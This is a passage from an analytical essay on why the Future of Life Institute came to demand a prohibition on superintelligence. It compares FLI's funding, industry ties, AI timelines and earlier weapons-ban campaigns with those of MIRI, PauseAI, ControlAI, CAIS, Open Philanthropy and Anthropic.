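FLI also produced the film *Slaughterbots* (2017) with Stuart Russell, in which swarms of small drones hunt and kill people. Sequels followed in 2021 and 2025. Tegmark told Wiblin that if such drones cost as much as a phone, one person could buy a million of them for a few hundred million dollars and in principle kill a million people. No soldier would be there to refuse the order. He said that people who had called the film unrealistic stopped after the UN reported on autonomous drones hunting people in Libya.

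FLI later used much the same methods against uncontrolled AI. It recruited eminent scientists to support a short demand, dramatized the danger in films and advertisements, and pointed to technologies the world had already agreed to restrict. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre cited government limits on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans.

FLI may therefore simply have responded to AGI as it had to autonomous weapons, by calling for a ban once the technology seemed near. In July 2015, researchers justified their proposed ban on autonomous weapons partly by saying that the weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". At the time, most experts thought human-level AI was decades away, and FLI asked only for research on it. When FLI's leaders came to believe that AGI was also years away, they began to treat it more like autonomous weapons.

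In 2015, the two technologies differed in their potential benefits as well as in how near they were. Civilians would lose almost nothing if nobody built autonomous weapons, but FLI hoped at the time that general AI would help to end disease and poverty. Its leaders could call for a ban on AGI as readily as for one on weapons only after they decided, as Aguirre had by late 2023, that AI tools could supply most of those benefits.

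The comparison also fits the Pause letter less well than the documents that followed it. FLI's weapons campaigns asked states for treaties, but in March 2023 FLI first asked the labs to stop voluntarily. It went back to appealing to states with its 2024 call for a moratorium and the Statement of 2025.

The companies had little to lose by joining the weapons campaigns, since they were not planning to sell autonomous weapons. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, all signed the 2018 pledge, and so did Musk. FLI could ask for a prohibition and keep its friends in the industry until it wanted to prohibit something they were building.

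FLI gained experience from the earlier campaigns for weapons bans, but little reason for confidence. The UN adopted the nuclear ban treaty in July 2017, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. Governments have not agreed on a general ban on autonomous weapons. FLI's leaders may have been encouraged by how many people signed and how many governments listened, but the countries and companies building the weapons had mostly continued.

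### Whose priorities the leaders served

Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher, had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critical paper about large language models that FLI cited in the Pause letter. She thought FLI had taken questionable ideas for granted in it and promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". She added that not everyone had the privilege of ignoring the harm AI was already doing.

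If she meant that FLI's supporters would gain financially, the evidence is mixed. Musk, an early donor and a signatory, was starting his own AI company that year and could have used a pause to catch up with OpenAI. Tegmark replied that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. FLI's reviewers have since given Musk's company, xAI, some of the lowest grades in the index. Tallinn had invested in Anthropic, which would also have had to stop training larger models during a pause. Buterin, FLI's largest supporter, has no role in its decisions and dislikes the campaign his money funds.

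Her complaint is stronger if it is about attention. FLI's founders and donors had worried about superintelligence for years, and within days the letter made it front-page news around the world. Researchers who studied biased or exploitative AI had never received that much attention. FLI had mentioned propaganda and job losses in the letter, and some people signed for those reasons. But FLI wanted to stop only the training of larger models, which would not have changed the systems already in use.

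Tegmark answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. FLI acted on this to some extent. In October 2023 it published a letter with Encode Justice, now Encode, asking for three US policies to address "both present harms and emerging threats". By May 2024 it was campaigning to ban deepfakes and offering up to $5 million for projects against the concentration of power.

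These additions were useful for recruiting allies, but Tegmark didn't invent the concerns to answer his critics. He had spent about a third of the 2022 interview on how algorithms choose people's news, and he also said that the poorest Americans were getting poorer while technology companies took more of the economy. He does tend to see present harms as early signs of a larger loss of control, whereas someone whom an algorithm has unfairly refused a loan may reasonably want a campaign about loans.

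Tegmark anticipated a related suspicion in *The Hopium Wars*, that people exaggerate AI's power in order to attract investors. He wrote that this might be true of company leaders but could not explain why academics agreed with them, or why employees risked their stock options to warn the public. His answer counters the charge of hype, but it doesn't address Mitchell's objection, which was about which dangers get attention, because sincere people can also neglect a danger.

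### What the leaders changed their minds about

Tegmark and Aguirre already believed that superintelligence was dangerous, and were already willing to prohibit dangerous technologies, when they were writing principles with the companies. Neither conviction can therefore have triggered the later demands, but the two do explain why FLI responded to news of rapid progress by seeking a halt, while Sam Altman responded to the same news by seeking to build faster.

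Of the leaders' convictions, Tegmark's changed view of whether a halt was possible is the most likely to have triggered FLI's shift. He changed his mind between July 2022 and March 2023, immediately before FLI's first request to stop. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in those months and the public began to pay attention, which helped change his mind. Tallinn later found more public support for regulation than he had expected. The effects of the leaders' convictions and of outside events are hard to separate, because the events influenced FLI by changing what its leaders believed.

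The belief that little would be lost by waiting is more likely to have been the leaders' own. No single event in 2023 showed that tools could deliver most of what people want from AI, and the companies' customers were buying ever more general systems. Aguirre argued for the belief in November 2023, and FLI repeated it in May 2024 on the page that proposed the moratorium. He may have held it well before he published the argument, since people often accept a conclusion long before they argue for it in print.

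FLI's policy did not fully match its leaders' convictions. Aguirre wanted to stop at AGI in March 2025, but in October FLI asked for a prohibition only on superintelligence. FLI more likely narrowed its demand to make it easier for signatories to accept than to satisfy public opinion, since its own poll had found that a majority also opposed building expert-level AI.

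## What comparison with other organisations shows

If one of the five proposed causes had been enough to make FLI demand a prohibition, other organisations with that cause should have demanded one too. Several groups shared FLI's fear of superintelligence but differed in their wealth, their closeness to the AI companies and what they asked for. Comparing them suggests that neither short timelines nor great wealth was enough. It also supports the idea that FLI's leaders acted when a halt began to look politically possible, because another research organisation changed its approach in the same year and gave that possibility as a reason.

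### How much a few cases can prove

A cause can matter even if the comparison shows that it was neither sufficient nor necessary. Rain contributes to many road accidents, although most drives in the rain end safely and some accidents happen in dry weather. Organisations can also make the same demand for different reasons, so the fact that a poor group wants a ban does not prove that FLI would have wanted one if it had stayed poor.

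There are also very few cases. Four yes-or-no factors (short timelines, large independent funds, ties to AI companies and earlier work on bans) can combine in 16 ways, and seven organisations can cover at most seven of them. A comparison also cannot test causes that affected every organisation. All seven saw GPT-4 come out and dealt with much the same governments. These shared circumstances might explain why several changed their positions at the same time, but not why others didn't.

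The groups are also closely connected. Jaan Tallinn is a director of FLI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and was an early investor in Anthropic. He also provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $1.06 million for CAIS and its political arm in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* (2026). The fund offered $1.6 million that year to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. When two of these groups agree, they may both have got their opinion from the same people.

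### MIRI's turn from research to a halt

MIRI is the closest match to FLI, because it spent many years supporting research before calling for a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on making such AI safe. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that its latest research programme had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, but still did not make a halt its goal.

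MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. In a strategy post in January 2024, it gave top priority to an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. MIRI had previously put more hope in a technical solution because the obstacles to such an agreement seemed so obvious. It then became less hopeful about the research and found the public and officials more receptive than it had expected. For example, an article by Yudkowsky was TIME's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer also opened a Senate forum attended by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

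Tegmark had changed his mind in much the same way between July 2022 and March 2023. Two organisations revised the same belief within about a year, which makes it more likely that the belief mattered. The evidence would be stronger if their leaders had not known each other's work so well. MIRI also had a reason to change course that FLI lacked, because its own research had failed and it needed something else to do.

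Timelines seem to have mattered less at MIRI. It already expected AGI fairly soon, though the models behind ChatGPT and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast for AGI was 2032, nine years away. Altman later said that superintelligence, a more advanced milestone, could be five years away. He was describing a possibility rather than a median forecast, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but MIRI's reason for wanting a halt was clearly not that it expected AI sooner than the people building it did.

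MIRI did not list the companies' conduct among the developments that changed its strategy. It was even encouraged that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement about extinction. An organisation could therefore go from research to seeking a halt without first feeling let down by the companies. FLI had been closer to them and had more reason to be disappointed.

Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed with the new strategy. In a note to the announcement, she argued that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She expected more from influencing decision-makers at the labs than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Her judgement of the politics differed from MIRI's even though she shared its funding and much of its evidence.

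MIRI was not poor when it changed course. In May 2021, the month of his gift to FLI, Buterin gave MIRI cryptocurrency worth $4.4 million, and an anonymous investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15.6 million, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). Together the gifts would cover about three years of MIRI's spending. But the investor limited how fast MIRI could use the larger gift, and the money did not make it grow. MIRI (2025) put its annual spending from 2019 to 2024 at between $5.4 million and $7.7 million, with the highest in 2020 and the lowest in 2022.

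MIRI also took a financial risk by changing its demand. At the end of 2024, it did not know how many of its research donors would fund a campaign (MIRI 2024). Its first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million in December 2025, against a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it received another $12.9 million early in 2026, including $10 million from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By then MIRI had been seeking a halt for more than two years. Calling for a halt can evidently attract large gifts, but MIRI could not have counted on them.

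### Campaigns without a fortune

PauseAI is the best evidence that a group can demand a halt without much money. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in May 2023. He recalled in *Should we pause AI development* (2024), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, that seven people came to its first protest. Three years later PauseAI Global had groups in more than 15 countries and had run on less than $600,000 in total. FLI spent nearly ten times as much on marketing in 2025 alone. Before Holly Elmore set up PauseAI US, a separate American organisation, she worked as a lone organiser, supported by a grant and by donations of roughly $400 to $10,000.

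PauseAI cannot show why an organisation with other work would change direction, because Meindertsma founded it to demand a pause. It also has close ties to FLI. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the Pause letter inspired PauseAI's name and that FLI has become its largest single funder. FLI also supports the American group, with a $200,000 grant listed in the Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026).

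Such a campaign is harder to sustain than to start. In mid-2026 PauseAI Global warned that it would run out of money in October and estimated that it needed $300,000 a year just to survive. FLI's fortune probably matters because it lets FLI campaign for years on a scale that volunteers could not match.

ControlAI, the group that drafted Britain's superintelligence bill, wants an international prohibition and says it lacks the money to win one. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, guess that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of success, and $500 million about 30%. Its actual spending is less clear. The Bundestag lobby register (2026) shows that its Washington body received between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations in 2025, almost all from Secure Future Research. ControlAI also has staff in other countries, so its whole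 budget is surely much larger.

ControlAI also shows that people with a stake in AI companies can support a ban. Connor Leahy, its US director, and Gabriel Alfour, who helped write the estimate, co-founded Conjecture, an AI company that raised venture capital from well-known technology investors, according to the EA Forum. But Conjecture describes its work as safety research, so its founders had less to lose from a prohibition than the head of a frontier company would.

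### Groups that feared superintelligence and did not seek a ban

In May 2023, two months after the Pause letter, CAIS published the statement that encouraged MIRI, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading labs signed it, though none of them had signed the Pause letter. CAIS did not ask them to change their work, so they could sign and keep building. FLI had won similarly broad support in 2015, when it asked only for research.

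CAIS then pursued regulation. Its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill on safety tests and liability, and did not campaign for a general halt. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Elon Musk's company xAI, which might have made calling for a halt awkward, but Krakovna's tie to DeepMind did not stop FLI from backing a moratorium. CAIS and FLI feared the same outcome and both had ties to Tallinn, so the fear alone was not enough to produce a call for prohibition.

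Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, offers a test of whether money explains FLI's move. It distributes the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has directed billions of dollars in grants. It recommended $1,186,000 for FLI's 2015 research programme and then, according to its own list of grants, made FLI a general grant every year from 2017 to 2020. The last of these, $176,000, was equal to more than a third of FLI's contributions that year. Open Philanthropy therefore knew FLI well. It also shared FLI's concern and had far more money, but it did not campaign for a ban.

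The case is better evidence about the effect of wealth than about the effect of independence, because FLI controlled its endowment after 2021, whereas Open Philanthropy needed the continuing agreement of one couple. Open Philanthropy was also close to the industry, having given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and taken a seat on its board. That may have discouraged it from opposing the companies, but it took the seat because it already thought it could make OpenAI safer from inside. MIRI credited a $10 million gift it received in 2026 to Moskovitz himself, so a donor can support a group that wants a halt without his foundation campaigning for one.

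Anthropic's founders are the clearest case of people who feared that dangerous AI was close and chose to build advanced AI themselves. They left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, and one of them, Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement two years later. They reasoned that if someone was going to build powerful AI anyway, careful developers should be among the leaders. Anthropic would now lose much of its future business under a prohibition, so its present opinions are weaker evidence. But its founders chose this course before they had a business to protect, though they may well have hoped to build a valuable one.

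### The pattern across the cases

| Organisation | Short timelines | Large independent funds | Ties to AI companies | Earlier work on bans | Final demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Yes | Yes, about $500 million | Close until 2023 | Yes, on weapons | Prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support |
| MIRI | Yes | Moderate, about $20 million in 2021 | Few | No | Worldwide halt to frontier AI development |
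| PauseAI | Yes | No | Few | No | Pause on advanced general-purpose AI until it is safe |
| ControlAI | Yes | No sign of any | Some, through Conjecture | None known | International prohibition on superintelligence |
| CAIS | Probably | No | Some, through its director | No | Priority for extinction risk; safety laws |
| Open Philanthropy | Mixed | Very large, but from one couple | Close | None on AI or weapons | No ban; grants for research and policy |
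| Anthropic | Yes | No, relies on investors and customers | Is one | No | Continued development with safeguards |

All four groups that want a halt expect powerful AI soon, so this expectation may well be necessary for such a demand. It is not sufficient, because Anthropic shares it without demanding a halt. Funding explains the groups' positions least well. The two richest nonprofits are on opposite sides, and PauseAI, one of the poorest, asks for a broader halt than FLI does.

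Ties to companies fit the groups' positions better. The groups with the fewest ties want a halt, and of the three groups that don't want one, two were close to a frontier company or were one themselves. FLI is a partial exception, since it had many ties when it wrote the Pause letter and lost most of them afterwards. But people who think a company can build AGI safely are more likely to join, fund or advise one. That belief could explain both the ties and the policy, in which case the ties themselves had little effect.

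Experience of weapons campaigns was not necessary for making such demands either, since MIRI and PauseAI made theirs without it. FLI's weapons campaigns may explain its reliance on open letters and famous supporters better than its aim of prohibition. MIRI decided against investing in protests and grassroots organising and put its effort into a book and a draft treaty.

The groups that want a halt differ from the others mainly in believing that nobody will learn to control superintelligence in time and that governments could stop everyone from building it. This explanation is partly circular, because anyone who holds both beliefs is most of the way to demanding a halt. MIRI's history provides less circular evidence. It despaired of controlling superintelligence in time by 2021, but adopted its new goal only when it began to think that governments might act.

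The comparison also helps explain why FLI's demand became narrower in 2025. In a 2024 post on its communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to persuade governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Several people had advised it to be more diplomatic, and it replied that staff at many other organisations agreed with it in private but gave the public "the watered-down version". MIRI named no one, but the description fits FLI reasonably well, since the Statement asked for less than Aguirre wanted. But recruiting ordinary people does not always require so narrow a demand. PauseAI is trying to build a mass movement around a pause on all advanced general-purpose AI.

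### Whether other campaigners influenced FLI

A sixth possible explanation is that FLI became stricter because its peers did. They could have persuaded its leaders, or made a long moratorium look less extreme by asking for more. The dates allow this in one case, that of MIRI. Its co-founder Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in March 2023, 14 months before FLI backed a moratorium of at least 15 years. MIRI announced its new goal nearly five months before FLI did.

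But by November 2023, before MIRI's announcement, FLI had proposed a safety standard that nobody could meet and Aguirre had published his case against building superintelligence. FLI also required worldwide consent before anyone lifted the moratorium. That condition follows from what Tegmark and Aguirre had been writing, and MIRI did not include it when it described its goal. Yudkowsky may well have made FLI's leaders more comfortable asking for a long halt, but the resemblance between the demands is too general to show that they took the idea from him.

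PauseAI is a less likely influence. On the podcast in April 2024, Meindertsma contrasted FLI's six-month pause with the one he wanted, which would last until developers could make AI "provably safe". About a month later, FLI published its 15-year moratorium, with a requirement for provable safety. The timing suggests a link, but FLI had already asked for formal proofs the previous autumn. Meindertsma also admitted that he did not know how to build or even define a provably safe system. If one group borrowed the idea from the other, PauseAI probably borrowed it from FLI.

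The Superintelligence Statement came out about five weeks after Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book became a bestseller, and Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the Statement, had endorsed the book. The book probably helped FLI get attention, but it is unlikely to have prompted the Statement, because FLI's pollster began interviewing people 13 days after the book came out and must have needed time to prepare. However, FLI's leaders could have known the book was coming and chosen a season when more people would be talking about superintelligence.

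By 2026 the groups were openly supporting one another. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of its campaign, carries an endorsement from Aguirre. He, Tegmark and Bourgon all testified at Canadian parliamentary hearings. ControlAI says it helped bring about those hearings with a single local employee, who briefed 89 lawmakers. It also says it began briefing lawmakers in November 2024, six months after FLI backed the moratorium, so this cooperation is little evidence of where FLI's demand came from.

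Influence between the groups probably explains some of the shared wording and much of the later coordination. It explains the original change less well, because FLI inspired and funded other campaigns at least as much as it followed them. Open Philanthropy's staff and Anthropic's founders also knew the arguments for a halt but did not demand one. FLI's leaders had to find those arguments convincing before anyone else's campaign could change FLI's demands.
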